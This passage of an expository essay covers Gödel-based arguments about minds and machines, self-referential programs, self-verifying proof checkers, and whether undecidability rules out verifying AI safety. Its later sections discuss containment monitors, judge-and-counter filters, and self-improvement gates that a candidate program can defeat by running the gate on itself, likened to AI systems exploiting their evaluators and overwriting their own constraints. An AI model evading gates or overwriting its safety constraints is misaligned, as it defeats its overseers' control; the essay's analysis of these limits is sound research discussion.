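EAT also includes the statement that the mind knows each of these principles. These principles describe an extremely powerful mind, which knows logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants this deliberately, because the more powerful the mind, the easier it should be to prove that it surpasses every machine. A failure to prove it under these assumptions is therefore more significant.

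The logician William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT, so in this setting Gödel was right to call it established. Reinhardt also distinguished three claims that a mechanist, someone who thinks that the mind is a machine, might make:

- Some machine proves exactly what the mind can prove. Reinhardt showed that this is consistent with EAT.
- The mind knows that some machine proves exactly what it can prove. Reinhardt conjectured that this is also consistent with EAT, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000.
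- There is a particular machine which the mind knows to prove exactly what it can prove. Reinhardt showed that this contradicts EAT.

The last claim fails for the reason Gödel gave. A mind that knew it was equivalent to a particular theory T would know that T is sound, because it knows that everything it can prove is true. It would then know Con(T), which T does not prove.

The last two claims differ in the way that knowing some ticket will win a lottery differs from knowing which one. The principles of EAT allow that an idealised mathematician could be a machine, and could even know this, without being able to know which machine. Gödel and Benacerraf had raised the possibility that we are machines who cannot identify our own program, and these results show that it is coherent. They also show that no argument from the principles of EAT alone can establish Lucas's conclusion. Lucas would need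 a further assumption, and Koellner can't find one in what Lucas wrote.

### Penrose's two arguments

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and extended it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He initially concluded that mathematicians do not discover truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. This is correct, but it is essentially Gödel's point. Mathematicians might still be using a sound algorithm they could not know to be sound.

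Penrose tried to rule this out in 1994. He argued that any algorithm for proving theorems amounts to a set of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians could see that each axiom is true and each rule valid, since they would hardly rely on rules they found dubious. They could then infer that the whole algorithm is sound. Chalmers objected that a simulation of a brain would instead take in a statement, perform an enormous computation and output "yes" or "no". We can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the original computation. A person could follow them reliably without being able to check that they are valid.

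Penrose (1996), replying to Chalmers and other critics, granted that an unknowable algorithm is logically possible but called it far-fetched, because it would have to establish truths that ZF cannot prove, such as the consistency of ZF, and nothing in our ancestors' lives would have selected for that ability. He concluded that natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, and that this capacity is not computational. The evolutionary argument is a good reason to expect a general capacity, but not to think that no program could have one. A short program can write down the consistency statement Con(T) for any theory T. It is harder to tell which theories are consistent, and people have no infallible method for this either. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, based his work on a theory of sets that turned out to be inconsistent.

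Feferman also found technical errors in Penrose's book, such as the claim that a consistent theory always remains consistent when its Gödel sentence is added as an axiom. PA + ¬Con(PA) is a counterexample. It is consistent if PA is, but its Gödel sentence is equivalent to the statement that the theory is consistent. That statement implies Con(PA), which contradicts the axiom ¬Con(PA). Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman agreed that the errors did not by themselves undermine Penrose's case.

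Feferman shared Penrose's conclusion but thought that Gödel's theorems did nothing to support it. He found it extremely implausible that the mind works like a computer. Working mathematicians, he wrote, combine heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration rather than searching mechanically through possible proofs. He also rejected Penrose's assumption that we come to trust a theory by grasping the abstract objects it describes. Logicians can sometimes prove that one theory is consistent if another is, which helps justify trust in the first when they have better reasons to believe the second.

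Penrose's second argument, also from 1994, is more subtle. It doesn't require mathematicians to examine a theory and see that it is sound. Let "I am T" mean that T captures every method of proof that is in principle available to humans. Here is the argument in simplified form.

1. Suppose that I am T.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so T is sound. Let T′ be T with "I am T" as an additional axiom. The new axiom is true, so T′ is sound too.
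3. The Gödel sentence of T′, G(T′), is therefore true, and T′ does not prove it.
4. I have now proved "if I am T, then G(T′)". T captures all my methods of proof, so T proves this as well.
5. T′ has "I am T" as an axiom, so T′ proves G(T′). This contradicts step 3, so I am not T.

Chalmers considered this argument much better than Lucas's, but thought its weak point was the assumption that I know my own methods are sound. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not I am a machine.

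If a reasoner's beliefs satisfy Löb's three conditions, with "I believe φ" in place of □φ, the proof of the second theorem applies to them. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that the reasoner can prove is true if and only if it does not believe D. If the reasoner is certain that it believes no contradiction, it can infer D. It then believes a sentence that is true only if it doesn't believe it, and so it contradicts itself.

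No step of this proof requires the reasoner to be a machine, so a mind with non-computational powers would run into the same trouble. Penrose takes the contradiction in his argument to refute "I am T", but Chalmers thinks that we should instead give up the claim to know that we are sound. (EAT does say that the mind knows its own proofs to be sound. It avoids this contradiction because K attaches to sentences and not to their code numbers, so the diagonal lemma cannot produce a sentence that denies its own absolute provability.)

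Penrose replied that a reasoner can safely trust itself if we count only statements of the form "program P never halts" as its assertions. A reasoner with some non-computational means of asserting all the true statements of this form, and nothing else, could privately reflect that all its assertions are true. The sentence D does not have this form, so it cannot be one of the reasoner's assertions, and no contradiction follows.

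This example is consistent, but the restriction causes problems for Penrose's argument. The statement "if I am T, then G(T′)" doesn't have the required form either. T could therefore match all my permitted assertions without proving that statement, and step 4 would fail. Penrose could instead let T′ consist of all the permitted statements I can derive from the assumption "I am T". But he would then have to claim that my reasoning from this assumption is provably sound, and a mechanist can deny that.

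Shapiro (2003), in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, reached a similar verdict, arguing that Penrose seems to apply "true" and "knowable" to all sentences without restriction, which makes his premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or depend on assumptions that a mechanist can reject. Per Lindström, in *Penrose's New Argument* (2001), also found the argument inconclusive. Stern (2018), in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, concluded that no consistent theory straightforwardly formalises it.

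More recent work has looked for the best way to formalise the argument. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner constructed a system called DTK, in which truth and absolute provability can apply to sentences that themselves mention truth and absolute provability. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but Koellner rejects two steps in which Penrose moves from a sentence to the claim that it is true or absolutely provable. Koellner maintains that the sentences in question have no determinate truth value. In *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), Corradini and Galvan defended both steps by interpreting the sentences as only about arithmetical formulas, but still found the argument partly inconclusive. Even a proof that the mind and T never coincide would leave open the possibility that T proves things the mind cannot.

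Penrose defended the second argument again at a 2006 conference for Gödel's centenary and in a 2011 paper. But in his 1996 reply he said that he did not regard it as the real reason to reject computational accounts of the mind. He had found the simple version convincing since learning of Gödel's theorem as a graduate student. He accepted that people might follow an unknowable algorithm, or that human mathematics might be unsound, but asked whether these explanations were plausible. He also predicted that a future theory uniting quantum and classical physics would be non-computable. Most logicians are unconvinced. *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) endorses a detailed review by Stanisław Krajewski that rejects both Lucas's argument and Penrose's.

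### What AI mathematics can test

AI systems became much better at mathematics in 2025 and 2026. This does not refute Lucas, who expected machines to outperform people at nearly everything and claimed only that each machine fails on one particular sentence. Nobody could test that claim on a current AI system, because the test would require specifying a theory that captures everything the system could ever assert and then establishing that the theory is consistent. Poor performance would not have supported Lucas either, since his argument fails at step 4 however well machines do at mathematics.

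Penrose, by contrast, predicted how machines would perform. His 1994 book contains a dialogue with a robot that is better at mathematics than any human, and in 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could converse as fluently as the one in the dialogue. Language models now routinely converse that fluently. He also expected that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding. Questioning still exposes errors in language models, but mathematics becomes harder to use as the test as they get better at it.

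Penrose might reply that these systems' understanding comes from the people who wrote their training data. He made a similar argument in 1996 about programs that look up stored answers, saying that somebody with understanding has to supply the correct ones. He also pointed out that a table of answers to every possible series of questions would be exponentially large. Stored answers can't explain a correct proof of something that nobody had proved before, so any such proof by an AI system would count against this reply.

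Proving theorems would not show that the system understands its proofs as a mathematician does. But Gödel's theorems are about which statements a reasoner can produce, and understanding matters to Lucas's argument only if it leads to different statements. Penrose's own example of a truth beyond ZF is the kind of statement produced by applying Gödel's procedure to ZF. A language model can also assert that ZF is consistent and give the usual reasons for believing it.

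## What a program can know and prove about itself

A program can produce a complete description of itself by storing part of its text and computing the rest. People sometimes argue that no system can contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. Buono's argument about infinitely many levels is one version. A finite text can't contain an exact copy of itself as a proper part, since the part would be shorter than the whole, but a program that computes the rest of its text doesn't need to store a full copy.

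### A program that prints itself

Consider this instruction:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes it out in full. A self-printing program, or quine, works the same way. We can build one in Python as follows.

1. Start with a program that stores a text c and prints it. This prints c, but not the commands around it.
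2. Let c be the text of the whole program, with a gap where c itself should appear. Python marks such a gap with %r.
3. Fill the gap with c, in quotation marks, before printing. The Python expression for this is c % c.

The result is a single line:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

Python turns the doubled percent sign in the stored text into a single one. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) gives almost the same program. It uses the stored text twice, as a template and as the material that fills it.

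John von Neumann used this idea in the late 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself. One component builds whatever a tape describes, another copies the tape without interpreting it, and a controller runs them in turn. The tape describes these three components but doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

A program can compute with its own text as well as print it. Let f be any computable function that turns each program into a program. The recursion theorem, which the American logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, states that some program e behaves exactly like f(e) on every input.

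Suppose we want a program that performs some task on its own source code, such as counting the letters in it. We write a program Q that performs the task on any text p, and let f(p) be the program that runs Q on p. By Kleene's recursion theorem, some program e behaves like f(e), so e performs the task on its own source code. Any program can therefore include a step that obtains its own source code.

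The proof closely resembles that of the diagonal lemma.

1. For any program u, let d(u) be a program that runs u on the text of u, treats the output as a program, and runs that program on its own input. We can write down d(u) without running u.
2. Let v be a program that computes f(d(u)) from u.
3. Let e be d(v). Given an input, e runs v on the text of v, which outputs f(d(v)). This is f(e), and e then runs it on the input.

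### Four kinds of self-knowledge

The recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own source code, though in practice it can usually read the file instead. Other kinds of self-knowledge are harder to get.

Many programs can predict their own output. A program that always prints 7, for example, could first work out that it will print 7. But no method works for every program. For any predictor that always finishes, the recursion theorem shows that there is a program that runs the predictor on its own source code and then outputs something other than the prediction. The prediction is wrong even though the program has its complete code and a working copy of the predictor. An outside observer can predict the program's output by running a copy of it. The program can't do the same, because the simulated copy would start a simulation of its own, and so on forever, though it can simulate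 itself for a limited number of steps.

A program can also often prove particular facts about its behaviour. For example, a sorting program could come with a proof in PA that it sorts every list. But for any consistent T that contains enough arithmetic, some programs have properties that T cannot prove. For instance, the program in the proof of Rosser's theorem never halts on its own text, but T does not prove this.

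If T satisfies the hypotheses of the second theorem, a reasoner whose assertions are the theorems of T cannot prove Con(T). The sentence Con(T) already contains a complete description of T's axioms and rules, so the obstacle is not a lack of self-description.

### A proposed threshold for self-improvement

In their July 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues use the recursion theorem to propose a condition for self-improving AI. Von Neumann observed that simple machines can only build machines simpler than themselves, while machines above some critical size can build others at least as complex. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that AI systems face a similar "introspection threshold", meaning that a system can keep improving without human help only if it can simulate its own operation and use the results to modify itself. Their model is a program that obtains its own source code, simulates itself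 for a limited time, scores the result and outputs a modified program, which then repeats the process.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a system needs this kind of self-description if it computes every modification itself and nothing outside it supplies its source code. This is close to true by definition, since a system that must output a modified version of its whole source code without being given that code has to contain the means of producing it. Real AI systems don't meet the second assumption. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are in a file that other programs can read. Zhang and colleagues count even a hardware instruction for reading one's own code as outside help, and reply that a system with such help is not autonomous. Even if we accept that definition, it gives no reason to think that a system with access to its own files would stop improving.

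Their "completeness" theorem, which states that any program of this kind can reach every possible source code through a series of self-modifications, is false as stated. By their definitions, a program's stored rules determine its successor, so a program whose rule is to change nothing never reaches any other code. Their proof substitutes a different rule, which accepts every change and runs through all possible texts. They infer that no safety constraint in a program's source code is secure against the program itself, and that constraints therefore need to be enforced from outside. That may be good advice, but the proof shows only that some self-modifying programs would overwrite their constraints.

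Their verdict on current language models rests on experiments, and they acknowledge that it does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. The evidence is mixed. In one study they cite, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it. Another found no sign that models have privileged access to their own knowledge of language. They also cite findings that models' revisions of their own work stop helping after a few rounds, and can make the results worse without outside feedback. These limitations concern prediction and judgement. Giving a model its source code would not by itself enable it to tell which changes are improvements.

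### Proof checkers that verify themselves

Self-verification has gone furthest with proof checkers. Verifying a checker involves proving that its code follows the rules of its logic and that the logic is consistent. The checker's own logic can often prove that the code follows the rules, because this is a particular fact about a program's behaviour. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits only the proof of consistency.

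In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison used HOL Light, a proof assistant with a kernel of about 400 lines of code, to verify a detailed model of its own core. He dealt with the second theorem in two ways. First, he used HOL Light's axiom that an infinite set exists to prove that the logic without that axiom is consistent. Second, he added a stronger axiom, which supplies a much larger infinite set, and proved that the full logic is consistent. His model left out the rules for introducing definitions, and he did not verify the actual code.

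Candle, which Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented in 2022, closes this second gap. It is a version of HOL Light built on CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked proof of correctness. They proved that every theorem Candle's machine code outputs is valid in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light. They wrote the proof in HOL4, a proof assistant with essentially the same logic, and assumed that a sufficiently rich universe of sets exists. If HOL4 is consistent, it cannot prove this assumption, because the assumption implies that HOL4's own logic is consistent.

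*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2025) describes a checker for Lean, written in Lean. Carneiro aims to prove that whenever the checker accepts an expression as having a certain type, Lean's rules assign it that type. Lean treats statements as types and proofs as expressions of those types, so this covers the checking of proofs. The checker can process all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro has verified its main functions for a fixed collection of definitions. He hasn't yet verified the parts that add new definitions or handle inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to construct their members (the whole numbers are an example). The verification also relies on some results that are still conjectures, because he found an error in his earlier proof.

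The part Carneiro has verified needs no stronger axiom, because it concerns the code and does not establish that Lean is consistent. His earlier consistency proof for Lean assumes ZFC plus any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, infinities so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Lean has since gained features that this proof does not directly cover. According to the abstract of a 2026 talk at the POPL conference, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, nobody has yet formalised a soundness proof for Lean.

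Gödel's theorems also affect the design of Lean4Lean. Carneiro thinks Lean probably can't prove that its checker always finishes, because such proofs generally need assumptions about as strong as those needed to prove consistency. In any case, Lean's checking procedure is known to run forever on some inputs. Lean4Lean therefore gives up after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, a limit high enough to check all of Mathlib.

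So far, the failures found in Lean's kernel have been ordinary programming errors. Carneiro discovered one when he could not prove that a function was correct. The kernel used a field with a limited number of bits to record whether an expression contained certain variables. When the field overflowed, the kernel treated a deeply nested variable as absent, which made it possible to prove a false equation.

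A bug in July 2026 attracted more attention. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes an account of how Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited an error in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report with a short example. Running a second checker gives some protection, but according to Lean's release notes (2026), one proof can exploit separate bugs in two checkers at once. According to later notes, the independent checker nanoda shared another bug with Lean, although the developers believe Lean4Lean does not have it.

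### Short proofs and weak theories

A theory T can prove weaker statements than Con(T) about its own consistency. In the 1980s, the Czech logician Pavel Pudlák studied the statement that no proof in T of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. A consistent T can prove this by checking every string up to that length, but that proof is exponentially long. Pudlák showed that theories such as PA have far shorter proofs, whose length grows only as a fixed power of n. A reasoner that uses PA could therefore give a proof of manageable length that no PA proof of at most a million symbols ends in a contradiction, but it could not prove the general statement that covers proofs of every length. Neither this proof nor a proof of Con(PA) in PA would reassure someone who doubts PA.

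Dan Willard constructed theories that can prove their own consistency because they are too weak for the second theorem to apply. They treat subtraction and division as basic operations in place of addition and multiplication, and they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, so they do not contain Q. Willard added an axiom stating that the theory, including this axiom, is consistent. Adding such an axiom to PA would produce an inconsistent theory, because it would prove its own consistency and the second theorem would still apply to it. Willard proved that his theories remain consistent, for suitable definitions of "proof". The theories prove their own consistency in one line, by citing the axiom, so the reason to believe they are consistent is Willard's proof, which is carried out outside them.

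### Proving consistency one case at a time

The logician Sergei Artemov claims that even PA can prove its own consistency, if we state consistency differently. He replaces Con(PA), a single sentence about all numbers, with an infinite series of statements: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, and so on. PA can prove each of these by calculation, but *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) also requires a "selector proof". This is a program that turns each number n into a PA proof of the nth statement, together with a single proof in PA that the program always succeeds.

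Artemov (2026) sketches such a program in *Provability of Consistency*. It takes the code of a PA proof and finds an upper bound on the complexity of the formulas in the proof. PA can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity, though not for all arithmetical formulas at once. The program uses the truth definition for that bound to construct a proof that every line of the given proof is true, and hence that its last line is not 0 = 1.

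None of this contradicts the second theorem, as Artemov stresses. PA proves that every statement in the series is provable. To conclude that they are all true, which is what Con(PA) states, PA would need a reflection principle for these statements, and that principle is equivalent to Con(PA). (Löb's theorem makes the general limit on such principles precise.)

His claim therefore depends on whether the series expresses consistency better than Con(PA) does. He argues that Con(PA) is too strong, because some structures that satisfy PA's axioms contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of these can behave like the code of a contradiction. But PA's other general statements also cover the extra numbers in such structures, and mathematicians still normally read those statements as being about the ordinary whole numbers. On that reading, Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent.

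A selector proof is also too easy to obtain. Artemov describes a trivial one, in which a program takes n and checks whether it codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the program writes out the check as a proof. If it does, the program uses the contradiction to derive that n codes no such proof. PA can prove that this program always succeeds. Artemov rules it out because it does not correspond to a genuine argument for consistency, and he points out that defenders of Con(PA) need a similar judgement to rule out Rosser's version of the consistency statement. This is a fair reply, but his own program has a related problem. Its construction also works for PA + ¬Con(PA), a theory that proves its own inconsistency, because that theory can also prove each of its axioms true. So a theory can have a selector proof of its consistency and still be badly wrong about itself.

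PA also has no selector proof for some theories, such as T = PA + Con(PA). If it had one, then T, with Con(PA) as an axiom, could prove that all the statements in the series for T are true. T would then prove Con(T), which the second theorem rules out. Artemov credits this limit to Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) treats selector proofs mainly as a technical tool, and suggests using them to show that one theory is consistent if another is.

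Artemov believes that his result removes a perceived barrier to self-verifying AI. But a system can already check whether a particular proof ends in 0 = 1 by reading the last line. To conclude that no proof in PA ends that way, it still needs Con(PA) or another assumption that PA cannot prove.

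## Whether undecidability rules out checking an AI system

Checking whether an AI system is safe requires facts about its behaviour, not a proof that its logic is consistent. People who argue that undecidability rules out such checks usually cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A behavioural property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never outputs a threat" is such a property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because it concerns the program's text.

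The proof shows that a tester for the property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property, and that some program S has it. (If the program that runs forever has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Given any program P and input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then behaves like S. If P halts on x, the new program has the property, because it behaves exactly like S. If P never halts on x, the new program runs forever on every input, so it lacks the property. Testing the new program for the property would therefore show whether P halts on x.

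Undecidability does not rule out verifying a particular AI system, though people often infer that it does. *The Verification Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Rice's and Gödel's theorems among its reasons for thinking that there are provable limits on our ability to guarantee AI safety. Rice's theorem implies only that every testing method fails on some program, which may be a different program for each method. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) makes a similar point. For any single program, a correct tester trivially exists, since either the program that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. We still need a good reason to believe one of these answers, and a proof can provide it.

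No suitable formal system can settle the safety of every program. But engineers choose which programs to build, and they can write a program with the proof in mind. For example, seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls memory and hardware. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. Xavier Leroy's C compiler, CompCert, comes with a proof that it preserves the behaviour of the programs it translates.

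A kernel also runs whatever programs its users install. Nobody can predict in general what these programs will do, but later proofs about seL4 establish that none of them can change memory it has no permission to change. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. A system that can run any program is unpredictable in this sense, but people can still prove specific properties of it.

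These examples don't show that anyone can verify today's AI systems. Training sets a neural network's billions of weights, and nobody arranges them to make a proof easy.

### Deciding whether a program is harmful

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal publication 2021) uses the halting problem to show that no program can decide whether running a given program on a given input would harm humans. Suppose such a program, Harm, existed. For any program T and input I, let HaltHarm be a program that runs T on I in isolation, so that it can't affect anybody, and then does something harmful. HaltHarm harms humans if and only if T halts on I. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

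"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" calls a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. The paper assumes that a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, could simulate every Turing machine, and concludes that nobody could contain it.

The proof about Harm is correct, but its conclusion depends on requiring the strategy to allow every harmless action. A strategy that stops the machine unless it can establish that an action is harmless would prevent all harm, but would also block some harmless actions. The proof also concerns predicting harm before the program runs. In the proof's model, harm comes from one explicit operation, so a monitor could let HaltHarm run and interrupt it just before that operation, without ever knowing whether T halts. Real harm is much harder to recognise than a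 labelled instruction, but not because of the halting problem.

A program can be formally verified even if it's written in a Turing-complete language, one that can express any computation, because the proof has to cover only that program. Klein's team verified seL4, which is written in C, a Turing-complete language. seL4 is a counterexample to another argument by Alfonseca and colleagues, that formal verification can't help because it works only for restricted classes of programs and developers would write a superintelligence in a Turing-complete language.

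In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. They propose building only systems that must halt. A single pass through a neural network always finishes, because it takes a fixed number of simple operations. If each input has L bits, one could in principle run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and submit each output to a "judge", a program that decides whether the output is acceptable. Alignment is then decidable, but the method is far too slow to use, because even inputs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, allow about 10^301 possibilities.

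Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to run the judge alongside the network and replace any output the judge rejects with a default it accepts, so that every output of the combined system passes. An agent that calls a language model in a loop might never produce a final output to check, so they would also add a counter that forces the agent to stop.

Guaranteeing that a system always halts does not by itself make its safety decidable. For any program P, there is a second program that, on input n, runs P for n steps and outputs something harmful if P has stopped by then and something harmless otherwise. The second program always halts, but it is safe on every input if and only if P runs forever, so a general method for deciding such safety would also solve the halting problem. The limit on input length is therefore essential to this solution. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that making alignment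 decidable does not make a system aligned.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that limits of this kind allow only one fixed system to be checked at a time. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. No program can therefore certify safety for all finite hardware configurations at once. Gumbau Mezquita thinks an AI that rewrites itself would need such a certificate, since it might take on any of those configurations. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee of safety.

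Rice's theorem implies that no method can tell, for every self-modifying program, whether it will stay safe, but some of these programs provably will. For example, if a program can act only through Melo and colleagues' judge and counter, and can rewrite everything except those two parts, its outputs will satisfy the judge even if it keeps changing forever.

Checking a finite system can still take an impractical amount of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result by Agarwal that deciding alignment over all inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which pass information through their layers once, without loops. A fast method that worked for every such network would also give fast methods for thousands of problems for which nobody has found one. The result covers the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to check.

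### A gate for self-improvement

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a program that proposes updates to itself and an automatic gate that accepts or rejects them. The gate could be a set of tests or a second AI system, but it must always reach a decision. They call a gate sound if it accepts only genuine improvements, and complete if it accepts every genuine improvement. They prove that no gate is both sound and complete.

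In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0. It scores 0 if it outputs anything else or never halts. Suppose that the current program, p, scores 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a candidate q that can obtain its own source code and run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. It then does the opposite of what the gate expects:

- If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0. The gate has accepted an update that is not an improvement.
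- If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1. The gate has rejected a genuine improvement.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, and they regard it as the formal counterpart of AI systems that exploit their evaluators.

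No program can reliably find one improvement, although that might seem easier than judging every candidate. Suppose a searcher receives p and the code of a program that lists proposals, and must return an improvement from the list whenever there is one. Moser and colleagues construct a list whose first item runs the searcher on that same list, then outputs 0 if the searcher chooses that item and 1 otherwise. Every other item is p. If the searcher chooses the first item, it has chosen a program that is no better than p. If it doesn't, the first item is an improvement, and the searcher has missed it by returning either p or nothing.

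Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, accepts each improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with probability at most 1/3. If it always halts, an ordinary program can try every possible sequence of coin tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate if that probability is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which is impossible. Hiding the gate's code may prevent anyone from constructing a candidate on which it fails, but such a candidate still exists.

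Moser and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover gates that consult a human, because such a gate is not a computable procedure. But if a computer could in principle simulate the human's decisions, the theorems would apply to that gate too. Even if no computer could, the human might still misjudge updates.

Limiting both the scoring and the search restores the guarantees. If the score counts only outputs produced within T steps, and the searcher considers a fixed number of proposals with a time limit for generating each one, the searcher can simulate every proposal and return the first that scores higher than p. The earlier trick fails because the candidate would have to run the searcher, which takes more than T steps, so the candidate would time out and score 0.

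However, this searcher finds improvements only in the time-limited score. Suppose a benchmark has 10 tasks, and the first program solves them all but exceeds the time limit on each. Its time-limited score is 0 and its true score is 10. The first update solves one task quickly, solves eight slowly and fails one, so its time-limited score is 1 and its true score is 9. Each later update speeds up one more task and fails one more. After five updates, the time-limited score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5, even though every update met the gate's standard.

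This is probably the paper's most useful result for people who build such systems, because the failure can occur without self-reference or an adversary. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

Another option is to give up completeness. A gate that rejects every update is sound but useless. A better one accepts an update only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does. If the proof system is sound, this gate never accepts a bad update, but it misses infinitely many good ones, because a program can list all the updates the gate would accept but no program can list all the improvements. If safety is the priority, missing some improvements may be acceptable.

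### The dispute over proof-based safety

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the best-known proponent of the view that nobody can fully verify advanced AI. Gumbau Mezquita credits him with introducing the term "unverifiability" in 2017 for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software and intelligent agents. Berlinski's *Is the AI control problem insoluble?* quotes Yampolskiy as saying that the best we can hope for is safer AI but "not 100 percent safe AI", and that this is not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He also says that such results don't justify giving up, because researchers can still make AI safer in proportion to their efforts.

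He is right that verification can't give absolute certainty, because proof checkers can have bugs, as Lean's did, and hardware can fail. But these doubts apply equally to seL4, and they don't come from Gödel's or Rice's theorems.

By contrast, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes that developers give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because developers can choose not to use a system that lacks a proof.

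The more serious objection concerns the first two parts. Even Melo and colleagues, who favour provable safety, say that the main practical difficulty with their filter is defining the judge. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* likewise argues that a suitable target for alignment can be difficult to specify. The specification of seL4 covers memory and system calls, which engineers can describe exactly, but whether advice about chemistry does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. A proof based on a wrong model of those people offers little protection. This difficulty would remain even if the halting problem were solvable, because a perfect tester would still need a definition of harm.

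### Press claims from autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, news sites reported that safe AI is mathematically impossible. RBC-Ukraine attributed the claim to a study in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, and another Ukrainian site repeated it under the headline *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI has been mathematically proved"). RBC-Ukraine doesn't give the study's title or authors, but Rice published his theorem in that journal in 1953, so the study is probably his original paper, which is about computability, not AI.

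The RBC-Ukraine article first argues that checking takes too long, claiming that it would take 8.4 quadrillion years to find the shortest route through 30 cities by trying every route. This is correct for a computer that tries a billion routes per second, but much better methods exist. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how researchers proved in 2004 that a route through 24,978 places in Sweden was the shortest, using the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. The RBC-Ukraine article also warns that six safety settings with ten options each give a million combinations. A computer could check these in a thousandth of a second at a billion per second, although the number grows quickly with more settings.

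The article's second argument is that, by Rice's theorem, nobody can guarantee an AI's safety in every situation. According to the article, scientists have therefore given up on proving safety mathematically and use only limited tests. The proposals by Dalrymple's and Melo's groups show that scientists have not given up on such proofs.

RBC-Ukraine published a similar article, based on one from the French outlet Futura. The article concludes that no AI could fully check another AI and guarantee its safety, because no universal algorithm can check other programs' behaviour. But an AI could check another AI that was designed so that its safety could be proved, or check a proof that came with it.

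*Sounding the Alarm on AI Alignment*, a November opinion piece in OpEdNews, claims that Turing's result "can easily be turned into a proof that alignment is impossible". Its argument is essentially that of Alfonseca and colleagues, whose 2016 preprint fits the piece's remark that the result is ten years old. They proved that there is no universal test for harm, which does not imply that every AI system is harmful. Many programs sort lists correctly, even though there is no universal test for that either.

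## The argument that a closed system cannot raise its own complexity

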